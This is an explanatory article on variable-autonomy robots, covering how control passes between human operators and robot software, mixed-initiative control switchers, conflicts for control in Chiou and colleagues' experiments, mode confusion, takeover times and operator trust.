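# Conflicts and hand-offs of control between people and robots when the level of autonomy changes

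## What does it mean for control to change hands between a person and a robot?

Variable autonomy is an approach to robot design in which the division of work between a person and the robot's software can change during a task. The person may steer for a while, leave the steering to the software, and take it back a minute later. Engineers have pursued the idea mainly for robots that work in places that are unsafe for people, such as collapsed buildings and damaged nuclear plants. Unlike a robot with one fixed way of working, these robots need someone or something to determine when control changes hands, and the person's choice may conflict with the software's.

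Suppose a rescue team sends a small wheeled robot into an earthquake-damaged office building to look for survivors. Its operator sits outside at a screen that shows the camera picture and a map of the ground floor. The operator can drive the robot directly with a joystick, which is called teleoperation. The operator can also click on a spot on the map, and the robot's software then plans a path there and follows it, which is called self-navigation. This rescue is invented, but *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021), *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) all use these two modes.

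A robot's level of autonomy is how much of its behaviour its own software decides. Teleoperation and self-navigation are two such levels, but longer scales exist. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. When the level changes on the search robot, control passes from the operator to the software or back, which is called a hand-off. The control switcher is the software that decides when the robot's side should make such a change. The 2019 preprint of *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, by Chiou and colleagues, treats the robot's hardware as a resource to which both the operator and the control software hold control rights.

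The word "autonomy" covers two things. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) separates self-sufficiency, which is what a robot can do without help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside direction. A robot can have the first without being given the second. Chiou and colleagues report that the robots used at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami had various autonomous functions, but responders ran them purely by teleoperation because they did not trust those functions. A change in the level of autonomy is a change in self-directedness, so the search robot is no more capable after the operator clicks on the map than it was before.

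### Trading control, sharing it, and who may change the level

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished trading control from sharing it, as the field still does. A person and a computer trade control when they take turns being active, and share it when both are active at once. The search robot described so far uses traded control, because either the joystick or the navigation software sets the wheel speeds, never both. If it also had a mode in which the operator pushes the stick forward and the software bends the path around a fallen beam, the two would share control in that mode, since both sets of commands would act on the wheels together, often as a weighted mix. Chiou and colleagues count shared control as one more level that a robot could switch into or out of. No hand-off happens within that level, and in most such systems the operator cannot influence how the software mixes the commands.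 A robot can therefore have shared control without variable autonomy, as Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, a review of 42 papers.

The important difference among robots that change their level of autonomy is who has the authority to make the change. Under human-initiative control, only the operator does. The operators in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) could switch levels at any time by pressing a joypad button. Chiou and colleagues found that people with such a button use it to return to the level they like best, to respond when the robot is doing badly, and sometimes to switch early because they foresee trouble, for instance when noise begins to appear in the sensor readings.

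In robot-initiative control, the robot initiates the switch instead of the operator. For example, a search robot might start navigating by itself whenever the radio link fails and return to joystick control when the link recovers, with no button for the operator to press.

Under mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the software can change the level of autonomy. For example, the operator clicks on a far room, and the robot slows down on the way among overturned chairs that are missing from the map. The control switcher detects that the robot is making less progress than it should and gives the joystick back to the operator. The operator thinks the software was about to get through, so they press the button to restore self-navigation. The definition of mixed initiative doesn't specify whose choice prevails. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable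 Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) told their 15 participants that the person and the software had equal authority over the level. In experiments with robots of this kind, the operator and the software have overridden each other in turn, which researchers call a conflict for control.

### Why let control move at all

A designer could rule out disputes over the level of autonomy by building a robot with only one level, but the operator then couldn't switch levels when tired or busy. Operators of the search robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 were exhausted and short of sleep, and they had little sensor information because of dust and bad light. Chiou and colleagues link their mistakes to these conditions. At Fukushima, plant workers in protective suits steered robots for many hours after brief training. A robot that can drive itself for a few minutes helps operators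 in such conditions, as well as those who have to tell the rest of the team over the radio what the camera shows.

An unreliable radio link is another reason for control to change hands. According to Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, most robots in urban search and rescue have worked on a tether, and the only one lost in the World Trade Center response was wireless. If the link fails, nobody can steer a teleoperated robot, but a robot that can raise its own level of autonomy can continue the search. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2025), which covers 38 papers on robots that both drive and handle objects, recommends onboard control when the communication delay is long and manual control when it is short, but finds few studies that tested this in realistic surroundings.

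Other conditions favour the person. Self-navigation depends on the laser scanner, so noise in its readings degrades the software's driving, while the operator may still see the corridor well enough on camera. Some decisions also need human judgement however good the sensors are, such as whether a motionless figure is alive or whether a risky crossing is worth attempting.

These reasons can conflict. Petousakis and colleagues had eight people explore a simulated arena while judging whether pairs of objects were identical or mirror images. When sensor noise coincided with the second task, the older of the two control switchers tested passed the driving to a participant who was already busy, and some participants voiced frustration. This is only an observation from a very small trial, in which none of the measured differences between the two switchers was statistically significant. But it shows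 why a rule based only on the robot's driving can trigger a hand-off at a bad moment.

Chiou and colleagues found that operators who could switch between levels of autonomy navigated better than operators with a single mode, such as pure teleoperation. Most of the wider evidence comes from artificial settings. Of the 28 experiments in Reinmund and colleagues' sample, half ran in simulation and most of the rest in purpose-built arenas or obstacle courses. Only four papers reported field tests. Few of the experiments reproduced the changing, unpredictable surroundings that are the main argument for variable autonomy.

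### From traded control to variable autonomy

Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed initiative" to Carbonell, who in 1970 applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. They credit *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) with bringing the term to teams of people and robots.

Kortenkamp and colleagues worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center on robots that carry out most of a task alone but let a person take over for a difficult part. Their simulated space-station robot had three levels of autonomy: autonomous, teleoperated, and a semi-autonomous level in which the software asked before each elementary action whether the person or the robot should perform it. Only the person could change the level. The hard part was returning control to the software, which had no record of what the person had changed.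 In one of their examples, the user means to grasp a light with the robot's left arm but mistakenly closes the right arm on a fire extinguisher. Their remedy was to keep the robot's monitoring running while the person was in control, so the software continues to check whether the left arm has grasped the light and also checks whether another arm has picked something up. On this account, a hand-off has to transfer up-to-date information about the situation as well as control.

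In 1999 the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, hosted a symposium on "agents with adjustable autonomy". Its chairs defined the term as adjusting an agent's autonomy to the situation, with either people or software able to start the adjustment. Work on space missions and on urban search and rescue followed. Ramesh and colleagues describe a progression from early systems that set the level of autonomy automatically to later ones in which the operator and software set it together. This progression fits the laboratory studies they cite, in which software moved tasks between a person and a machine according to the person's performance or brain activity. It fits the NASA work less well, because the person made every change there. The two lines of research seem to have started with opposite approaches and both arrived at mixed initiative.

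Johnson and colleagues doubted that the level of autonomy was the right thing to adjust. They objected that adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative both focused on who gets which task and neglected how each party's work depends on the other's. They argued that greater independence alone does not make a robot a better partner if it cannot report its status or accept guidance from the person.

Researchers use inconsistent terms for these changes in autonomy. Of the 42 papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 30 define their central concept, and they use six different names for it. Some papers use "adjustable autonomy" for changes that the operator makes and "adaptive autonomy" for changes that the robot's software makes; others treat the two as synonyms, or add "sliding autonomy" as a third. The review uses "variable autonomy" for all of them and defines it as a way for people and robots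 to work together in which the level of autonomy shifts mid-task as circumstances change. The 2025 mini-review divides the field into systems that change autonomy and systems that share it, and uses "sliding autonomy" for cases where only the machine makes the change. Because usage varies, readers have to check who has the authority to change the level of autonomy in each paper.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes using decision theory to determine how and when an operator should intervene. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) extends rules for transferring control to cover present-day software agents.

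### Describing a mixed-initiative system

Jiang and Arkin wrote their taxonomy because they thought many systems were wrongly called mixed-initiative. They define mixed initiative as a strategy for human-robot teams in which people and robots seize initiative from each other, or give it up, as opportunities arise during a mission. An initiative is any element of the mission that a team member can control, from wheel motion to the choice of goals. It counts as "mixed only when each member is authorized to intervene and seize control of it".

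The first dimension of Jiang and Arkin's taxonomy, the span of mixed initiative, counts how many elements of a mission the person and the robot can each take over from the other. The elements are goal setting, planning and execution, and one counts only if both sides may control it and each may take it from the other. A team with a count of zero is disjoint, while counts of one, two and three make it slightly, mostly and significantly joint. A search robot under human-initiative control is disjoint because the software can never take anything over from the operator. Eight of the sixteen systems in their survey were also disjoint.

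The second dimension is how the robot's system determines when to take control. A reactive system responds directly to a signal, so the robot starts driving itself when the link drops, for example. A deliberative system first weighs the advantages and disadvantages of a change, using an estimate of the operator's state, the task and the surroundings. This takes longer but can detect problems that no single sensor reading reveals. Hybrid systems combine both approaches.

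The third dimension is how the person and robot coordinate the hand-off. In explicit coordination they communicate openly, for example through a warning before a takeover or an agreed procedure. Jiang and Arkin cite a proposal by Bruemmer and colleagues (2003) in which the robot would announce that it was taking control and the person could veto it. In implicit coordination each side anticipates the other and adjusts without a message. The search robot's operator might let go of the joystick to answer the radio, and the software would respond by taking over the driving. Jiang and Arkin stress that this works only if both parties have an accurate shared understanding of each other's needs and expected actions, and of the state of the task. A team may also alternate between the two styles as conditions change, or have no coordination at all, in which case whoever takes control does not tell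 the other. Most of the surveyed systems had no coordination, because their designers had concentrated on when to take the initiative and paid little attention to how.

The categories are hard to apply. Jiang and Arkin list a design by Adams and colleagues (2004) under the heading "not coordinated", but the text below the heading calls the same group explicitly coordinated. The design's only provision was a rule that the person wins any conflict. Chiou and colleagues' control switcher is also hard to place. They class it as explicitly coordinated, which is defensible because a screen showing the current level gives the operator feedback, one of the explicit methods Jiang and Arkin list. But the switching rule has no step at which the operator can agree or refuse beforehand, so the operator has to guess when the next change will come, which is closer to implicit coordination.

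In one experiment, Ramesh and colleagues did not teach participants how this switcher or the one it was compared with worked, to avoid influencing their behaviour. The participants had practised driving and changing levels, but they had little basis for predicting when the software would change the level.

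## What happens when both the operator and the robot can take control?

Under mixed-initiative control, the operator and the control switcher can each reverse the other's last change of control. A conflict for control is a cycle in which each hand-off triggers the next, as when the software takes control from the operator, the operator takes it back, and the software takes it again. One override doesn't make a conflict. For example, if the software starts driving while the operator is on the radio, and the operator picks up the joystick after the call, control has changed hands twice without such a cycle.

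Chiou and colleagues reported such conflicts in 2021, after testing a control switcher on a simulated robot and then on a real one. They ran the second experiment to find out whether the switcher would also work outside the simulation, and they attributed its less clear results to conflict. They had not designed either experiment to study conflict. Chiou's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-based Control*, had already described both experiments and used the term "authority conflict", so the data are at least four years older than the journal article.

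### How the switcher detects poor progress

The switcher judges the driving against a standard set by a navigation planner, which runs all the time, whoever is steering. The planner uses the map, the robot's position and the goal the operator has set on the map to work out the shortest route, and it continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving along it. It ignores any obstacle that the sensors detect but the map doesn't show, so Chiou and colleagues describe its recommended speed as an upper bound on what the robot can achieve.

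The switcher subtracts the robot's actual forward speed from this recommendation to get the shortfall, e:

e = planner speed − actual speed

The robot in the experiments had a top speed of 0.4 metres per second (m/s), but it could only accelerate gradually, so the planner never recommended a speed more than 0.1 m/s from the robot's current speed. The shortfall could therefore never exceed 0.1 m/s, which it reached when the robot stood still but should have been driving.

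Robots slow down briefly for many harmless reasons, so the switcher doesn't respond to single readings. It keeps a running average, E, in which the newest shortfall has a weight of 6% and the previous average has a weight of 94%:

E(t) = 0.06 e(t) + 0.94 E(t−1)

In the first version of the switcher, the level of autonomy changed whenever E exceeded 0.07 m/s, whether the operator or the robot was driving. Control could therefore pass from a distracted operator to the robot, or back to the operator when self-navigation got stuck.

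Suppose the operator puts the joystick down to answer the radio, and the robot stands still with a constant shortfall of 0.1 m/s. If E starts at zero, it equals 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ) after n updates. That gives 0.006 after one update, 0.046 after 10, 0.069 after 19 and 0.071 after 20, when the software takes over. If the operator had gone back to driving at the recommended speed after five updates, E would have peaked at 0.027 and then fallen. A constant shortfall of 0.05 m/s would never trigger a change, because the average can't rise above the shortfall.

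Chiou and colleagues based the two settings, 0.06 and 0.07, on human behaviour. They replayed recordings from an earlier study of human-initiative control with many combinations of settings, and kept the combination whose proposed changes came closest in time to the operators' actual changes. They penalised a combination for every proposal more than five seconds away from an actual change.

In a small pilot experiment, this version changed the level so often that Chiou and colleagues called it intrusive and impractical. They blamed its oversensitivity to drops in performance. The rule had only one input, so it treated an operator who was driving slowly on purpose like one who had stopped paying attention. The recordings used for tuning may have made the problem worse, because settings chosen to match them could reproduce needless changes along with useful ones. One operator in the earlier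 study, for example, changed levels 37 times in a single run, at almost every corner, even where Chiou judged that this did not improve performance.

The second version, which both experiments used, replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, a method in which a value can belong partly to two categories at once. It sorts E into small, medium and large, with overlapping boundaries, and it also takes account of the robot's current speed. It then applies three rules:

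1. If the error is small or medium, keep the current level.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current level.

The rule about reversing exists because a driver who backs up is probably trying to get the robot out of a tight spot, and switching control mid-manoeuvre could cause a collision.

Chiou and colleagues expected the overlapping categories to make the switcher less intrusive, but their published boundaries suggest that the overlap changed little. "Large" outweighs "medium" once the error E reaches about 0.074 m/s, so a robot that stands still would trigger a change after 22 updates instead of 20. The exemption for reversing is a bigger change, but it is narrow. E keeps building up while the robot backs away from its goal, so it is still large when the operator starts to drive forward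 and the exemption ends.

After any change of level, the switcher resets its average and cannot make another change for 3.2 seconds, according to Chiou. The operator hears an alarm identical to an aircraft's engine-failure warning and a synthetic voice that names the new level, and sees a notice on the screen.

### The simulated arena

For the first experiment, Chiou and colleagues invited back people who had taken part in their human-initiative study seven months earlier, and 16 of the 24 came. The participants drove a simulated robot from one end of the same 11 by 13.5 metre arena to the other and back. In one zone, the researchers added noise to the laser scanner. In another, they distracted participants with ten cards that showed pairs of objects to compare, the same kind of task that Petousakis and colleagues used. They told participants to give the cards priority and drive only if they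 had attention to spare.

Each participant did one run under mixed-initiative control and one under robot-initiative control, both with the same switcher. The figures for human-initiative control came from the same participants' runs in the earlier study.

Participants finished in 418.5 seconds on average under human-initiative control, 392.3 seconds under robot-initiative control and 374.2 seconds under mixed-initiative control. All three differences were statistically significant. After each run, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which a higher score means a heavier workload. The average score was 43.6 for human-initiative control, 33.2 for mixed-initiative control and 28.9 for robot-initiative control. With the switcher's help, participants also got through the cards in about 34 seconds instead of 40, as fast as when they did the cards without driving.

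These figures favour the switcher, but practice may explain part of the gain. Every participant had done the human-initiative run first, in the same arena and with the same kind of cards. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that practice in choosing when to switch cannot account for the robot-initiative result, since participants did not control the switching in that run. But practice in driving could still account for some of it, because the robot navigated by itself for only about half of that run, and participants spent the rest steering through an arena they already knew.

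The comparison between mixed-initiative and robot-initiative control is more reliable, because the researchers varied the order of those two runs. Under mixed-initiative control, however, Chiou and colleagues report that the switcher made only 1.3 of the 13.6 level changes in an average run, and none for four of the 16 participants. There was little opportunity for a conflict, because the operators had no reason to leave the route, and when the robot stood still, it was usually because they were busy with the cards, a situation the switcher handles well.

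### The office building

The second experiment used a real robot in a corridor, two offices and an open space on one floor of a computer science building at the University of Birmingham. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had also been in the simulated experiment. Most were young men who played video games. Working from a separate location, they drove the robot to the centre of each of three search areas in a fixed order and then back to the start. Each area contained a stuffed animal representing a victim (a meerkat for a living one, a teddy bear for a dead one) and a sign that warned of radiation, flammable material or a biological hazard. After leaving an area, participants marked on a paper floor plan what they had seen, where it was and how the robot had got there.

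Conditions in the building caused problems for both the operator and the robot. The researchers had narrowed the entrance to one office with a box, which they left off the robot's map. Shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner in some places. In one office, a weak Wi-Fi signal delayed the picture and the commands.

Each participant did one run with teleoperation only, one under human-initiative control and one under mixed-initiative control. This time the researchers rotated the order of all three. The average times were 366.3 seconds for teleoperation, 327.9 for human-initiative control and 349.5 for mixed-initiative control. Human-initiative control was significantly faster than teleoperation. Mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the switcher to the operator's button helped, hurt or made no difference.

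The number of changes in autonomy level did differ significantly, averaging 15.08 per run under mixed-initiative control and 9.08 under human-initiative control. The software made 3.42 of the 15.08 changes.

| Experiment and control mode | Completion time (s) | Workload score | Changes of level per run | Changes made by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, human-initiative | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 | none |
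| Simulated, mixed-initiative | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulated, robot-initiative | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Real robot, teleoperation | 366.3 | 38.9 | none | none |
| Real robot, human-initiative | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.08 | none |
| Real robot, mixed-initiative | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.08 | 3.42 |

### How one conflict unfolds

Chiou and colleagues placed every sign where the camera could see it from the centre of the room, and they expected operators to stop there. Some operators drove up to the signs anyway, to read the letters or get better light on them. The following sequence shows what the switcher's rules imply in such a case.

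The operator has set the centre of an office as the goal and is driving in by joystick. The camera shows a hazard sign near the wall, but the letters are too small to read, so the operator steers towards the sign and stops in front of it. The switcher has no information about the sign. Its planner still recommends a speed for reaching the centre of the room, so the shortfall builds up while the robot stands still. When E becomes large, the alarm sounds and the software takes over, turning the robot away from the sign and driving it towards the centre.

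The operator hasn't finished reading the sign, so they press the button and drive back to it. The average restarts from zero and the switcher is blocked for 3.2 seconds. But the goal on the map is still the centre of the room, so if the operator is still in front of the sign when the block ends, the shortfall builds up and the software takes over again.

The block was too short to prevent this. Chiou concluded that the conflict plays out over a longer period, perhaps several seconds at a time. A longer block would give the operator more time at the sign, but would also leave the robot idle longer when the operator really had turned to something else. It also would not correct the wrong goal, which keeps the cycle going.

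A different conflict arose when some operators struggled to steer through the narrow gap beside the unmapped box. Because the box was not on its map, the planner recommended a normal speed, so the switcher detected poor progress and handed control to the software. Operators who were still in the middle of the manoeuvre took control back.

When Chiou and colleagues built the switcher, they assumed that the operator would be willing to give up or accept control whenever it changed the level, and that whoever received control could correct the poor performance. Both assumptions fail in front of the sign. The operator is unwilling to hand over control because the inspection isn't finished, and the software can't improve performance because its route leads somewhere else. At the box, the operator may be just as unwilling, and the software is a doubtful replacement, since the researchers put the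 box there to make self-navigation slow down or get stuck.

Chiou and colleagues trace both failures to a mismatch between the operator's idea of good performance and the switcher's measure of it. This mismatch also undermines another of their listed assumptions, that the planner can supply a valid standard for the task. In front of the sign, the planner was measuring progress on a task that the operator had put aside. If it had measured progress towards the sign, it would have been less likely to detect a problem, and the operator's willingness to hand over control might never have become an issue.

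The diagnosis also covers the operator's side. The operator and the software could override each other at once, even when they were wrong, and operators who found the software's changes intrusive became unwilling to give up control. The proposed remedies were software that infers what the operator is trying to do, a way for the two sides to negotiate, and messages that explain why a change was made.

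### How far the data support the diagnosis

There is good evidence that conflicts occurred. The researchers describe specific occasions, and the participants' comments are consistent with these accounts. Many participants said they generally trusted the switcher because some of its changes made sense, but that it kept them from driving freely and was intrusive at times. Others thought it was redundant because they could easily press the button themselves.

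How often conflicts occurred is much less certain, because Chiou and colleagues did not count them but inferred them, partly from the higher number of changes under mixed-initiative control. At first sight, the numbers fit this inference very well. If operators had made as many changes as they did under human-initiative control, and had also reversed every change the software made, the total would have been 9.08 + 3.42 + 3.42, or 15.92 changes per run. The actual figure was 15.08.

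But the same calculation for the simulated experiment, in which the researchers reported no conflict, gives 10.4 + 1.3 + 1.3, or 13.0 changes, and the actual figure was 13.6. The calculation fits both cases because the robot had only two levels of autonomy, so every change reverses the one before it. Suppose the software takes over while the operator is drawing on the floor plan, and the operator takes the joystick back a minute later to look around the next room. That adds two changes to the total, just as a dispute over a hazard sign would. A record of who made each change, and when, could help distinguish conflict from ordinary use. Repeated reversals within seconds of a takeover would suggest conflict, while a single reversal much later would suggest ordinary use. Chiou and colleagues had used time-stamped records of operators' changes to tune the switcher, but they published no such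 analysis of the mixed-initiative runs.

Chiou and colleagues also compared how often each operator changed levels under human-initiative and mixed-initiative control. In simulation, people who changed levels often under one tended to do so under the other, with a correlation of 0.849. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two counts rose exactly in step, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) In the office building the correlation was 0.472 and not statistically significant, which they take as a sign that conflicts had disturbed people's usual patterns. Twelve people are too few to show this, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.472 runs from about −0.14 to 0.82, which includes correlations almost as strong as the one in simulation.

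The data don't show whether the conflicts slowed people down. Participants who experienced more changes by the software took longer to finish, with a correlation of 0.681. The conflicts may have delayed them, but Chiou and colleagues say the reverse is also possible, with struggling participants making slow progress and so triggering the switcher. Longer runs also give the software more time to make changes, which would produce some correlation even if conflicts caused no delay. With only 12 participants, the plausible range for the correlation is wide, from about 0.18 to 0.90.

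Two other results weaken the case that conflicts caused the delays. The total number of level changes under mixed-initiative control had no significant correlation with completion time, although runs with many disputes should have had more changes and taken longer. Some people change levels often out of habit, however, which could hide the effect. The number of changes made by the software also had no significant correlation with workload scores, which does not support Chiou and colleagues' suggestion that dealing with the conflict used up attention operators needed for their tasks.

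Chiou and colleagues nevertheless consider conflict the main reason why mixed-initiative control did less well in the building than in the simulation. The order of the runs offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. In simulation, participants always did the human-initiative run first, so mixed-initiative control benefited from any practice effect. In the building the researchers rotated the order, so mixed-initiative control could have lost its lead even if operators and software had never disagreed. The building also had different tasks, a real radio link and an unmapped obstacle, any of which could have changed the result.

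An experiment would have to vary the conflict itself to measure its effect on performance. For example, the same people could search the same rooms with two versions of the switching software that differ only in whether they have the operator's current goal. If the version with the correct goal produced fewer quick reversals and faster runs, the delay would be much easier to attribute to the conflict.

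## Why do sudden or unexplained transfers of control go wrong for people?

A robot's level of autonomy can change instantly, but its operator needs time to understand the change and respond. Suppose the search robot gets stuck among the overturned chairs and the control switcher hands the driving to its operator, who is describing a stairwell to the rest of the team over the radio. The operator first has to notice the change, then work out that the robot is now in a mode where it will stand still until someone moves the joystick. Before they can drive, they still have to find out where the robot is, which way it is facing and what is blocking it, and then decide whether to accept control or give it back.

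A sudden hand-off makes the operator responsible for the robot before they have had time to prepare. With ten seconds' warning, they could end a radio call and look at a map while the software was still controlling the robot.

A missing explanation mainly affects the operator's decision about what to do next. The operator sees a stationary robot and a notice that it is now in teleoperation mode, and has to guess whether the robot is stuck, the laser readings are noisy or a harmless pause triggered the switch. If they guess wrong, they may return control to software that can't drive the robot, or drive into whatever stopped it.

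The decision is also hard when the software takes control from the operator. When it took over from people inspecting hazard signs in the office building, they had to judge whether it had detected a real problem or had the wrong goal.

### Losing track while the software drives

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them and what is likely to happen next. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) uses Mica Endsley's 1995 model, which divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. For the search robot's operator, perception is seeing a chair leg on the camera picture, comprehension is realising that the chair blocks the planned route, and projection is foreseeing that the robot will get stuck there in a few seconds.

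An operator learns much about a robot's surroundings by driving it, because each push on the joystick changes the camera picture and shows how the robot responds to the floor. While the software drives, the operator can turn to other work and ignore the picture. The operator therefore tends to know least about the surroundings after using the robot's autonomy as intended.

In the experiment reported in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, participants let the robot navigate itself for 71% to 84% of the time on average, depending on the group and the run. All the collisions happened during teleoperation. The published figures don't show how many came just after a hand-off, so either lost awareness or poor joystick skills could explain them.

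Returning control to people more often might keep them better informed. *Analyzing the effects of dynamic task allocation on human-automation system performance*, an MIT thesis, lists overtrust, complacency and reduced situation awareness as risks of too much automation in aircraft and spacecraft. It describes moving tasks between the operator and the automation as one attempt to prevent these problems. But each move is another hand-off that places its own demands on the operator.

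### Not knowing which mode is active

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another. The idea became prominent through research on airliner cockpits, including work by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in the 1990s. Autopilots by then had many modes, and some could change without a direct command from the pilots.

The same setting can have very different effects in different modes. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg airport, and 87 people died. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same setting produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which was far too steep.

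A search robot with two modes gives its operator less to remember, but mixed-initiative control, in which either the operator or the software can switch modes, adds a timing problem. Suppose a single button switches between teleoperation and self-navigation. The operator sees that the robot is stuck and reaches for the button to take over. Half a second before they press it, the software switches to teleoperation, so the press switches the robot back to self-navigation. The robot keeps navigating by itself, even though the operator and the software both acted to put the operator in control. A separate button for each mode would prevent this error, because pressing the teleoperation button would select teleoperation whichever mode was active.

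Confusion can also leave the robot idle. An operator who has missed a hand-off may wait for the software to continue, while the software waits for a joystick command.

The alarm, synthetic voice and screen notice in Chiou and colleagues' experiments help operators with the first two steps, noticing the change and identifying the mode, but not with understanding why the level changed. Chiou and colleagues report that repeated changes in the office building left operators confused about what they should do. They did not test whether participants knew which mode was active, so the operators may have been confused about why the software changed the level, or about who ought to be driving, rather than about the mode.

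### What it costs to move attention

Even an operator who knows which mode is active has to take attention from something else to drive. Johnson, Duda and colleagues (2017), in *A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention, Situation Awareness, and Performance*, modelled this shift of attention for pilots who switch from autopilot to manual flight. Separate parts of their model represent how a pilot estimates the state of the vehicle from the instruments, how the pilot steers, and where the pilot looks. In the model, where the pilot looks depends on how noticeable an instrument is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often the reading is likely to change and how much it matters.

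When the pilot takes over, the combined demands may exceed the pilot's available attention. The pilot then looks less often at low-priority instruments and becomes less certain of their readings. Johnson, Duda and colleagues define this growth in uncertainty as a loss of situation awareness. In their model, uncertainty also influences where the pilot looks next, so the pilot eventually returns to neglected instruments.

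The same applies to the search robot. An operator who has just taken the joystick watches the camera to get past a chair and stops checking the map. If the robot can move at 0.4 metres per second, after five seconds it could be up to two metres from where the operator last saw it on the map. Glancing at the map removes most of that uncertainty but takes attention away from the chair.

Johnson, Duda and colleagues checked the model against data from simulated lunar landings. Its predictions of how people divided their attention among the instruments were off by 3.6% or less on average, and its predictions of workload and situation awareness resembled the experimental results. This is good evidence for the model in the setting it was built to explain, but weaker evidence that it applies to a robot operator who must also talk on the radio and cope with a delayed picture.

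Chiou and colleagues use the model to explain both of their experiments. They argue that the switcher in the simulated arena relieved operators of deciding when to change levels, leaving more attention for driving and for the comparison cards, while in the office building the conflict for control drew attention away from the search. The explanation is plausible, but they applied it after seeing the results and did not measure where operators looked. They could use the model to explain a switcher that lowers workload or one that raises it, so the results don't test it. Eye tracking could test the model by showing whether operators neglect the map for longer after the software changes the level than after they change it themselves.

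### How long people need to take over

Researchers on automated driving measure takeover time, usually from the car's request to take over until the driver does so. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and tended to take longer when they had been doing another task. A warning just long enough for the average driver would therefore have been too short for many others.

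Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, compared warnings of five and seven seconds. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally responded less well. A driver can grab the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. This is a reason to measure what people do after a hand-off as well as how quickly they start.

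People taking over a robot probably also need longer when they are busy and act on less information when they are hurried, but the takeover times for cars don't carry over to robots. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels more than 180 metres in six seconds, while a robot at 0.4 metres per second travels 2.4 metres. A slow ground robot can also usually stop and wait, which a car in fast traffic can't safely do. A late takeover is therefore less dangerous for the robot, although a survivor may still be waiting for help.

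Other differences make the robot operator's job harder. A driver sees the road directly and feels the car turn, while the operator has to reconstruct the robot's surroundings from a camera picture and a map, both of which may be delayed by a weak radio link. Driving studies also concentrate on the car giving control to the driver, so they offer little guidance on what happens when software takes control from a person in the middle of a manoeuvre, as Chiou and colleagues' switcher did at the narrow office entrance.

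### Trust, personality and practice

People may cope better with hand-offs once they know the system. Two papers examine this using one experiment with a simulated robot. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* reports how participants judged the robot and themselves, and *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* reports how their performance changed. The researchers first presented the second paper in 2019, so its data are older than its 2023 date suggests.

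Twenty people took part, ten under human-initiative control and ten under mixed-initiative control. After 20 to 25 minutes of training, each participant drove the robot to a victim and back five times in an arena of about 576 square metres. In each run, the researchers disturbed the laser scanner for 30 seconds and, at a different time, had the participant compare objects for 30 seconds. After each run, participants used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions.

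| Average rating | Human-initiative, first run | Human-initiative, fifth run | Mixed-initiative, first run | Mixed-initiative, fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Trust in oneself | 4.15 | 4.7 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 | 4.7 | 4.15 | 4.8 |

All three increases were statistically significant under mixed-initiative control, and none was under human-initiative control. But ratings rose in both groups, and the researchers did not report a test of whether the increases differed, so the results don't show that trust grew faster when the software could take control.

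The participants also had very little experience of the software taking the initiative when they gave their ratings. In the mixed-initiative group, the software changed the level of autonomy an average of 1.3 times in the first run and only 0.6 times in the fifth, yet trust was highest in the fifth. The average and spread for that run imply that six participants experienced one such change and four experienced none. The participants may mainly have been rating a robot that navigated well and seldom interfered.

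Mixed-initiative participants who reported better shared understanding with the robot finished faster (correlation −0.72) and changed autonomy levels less often themselves (−0.66). Understanding may have helped them work with the switcher, or doing well may equally have led them to conclude that they and the robot understood each other.

The researchers also measured locus of control, a person's belief about whether they or outside forces determine the events in their life. On a questionnaire scored from 28 to 140, a high score indicates an internal locus, meaning that the person believes events depend mostly on their own actions. Under mixed-initiative control, the researchers found no significant correlation between this score and trust, performance or changes of level. They therefore saw no sign of the resentment that a strongly internal operator might be expected to feel when software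 takes over.

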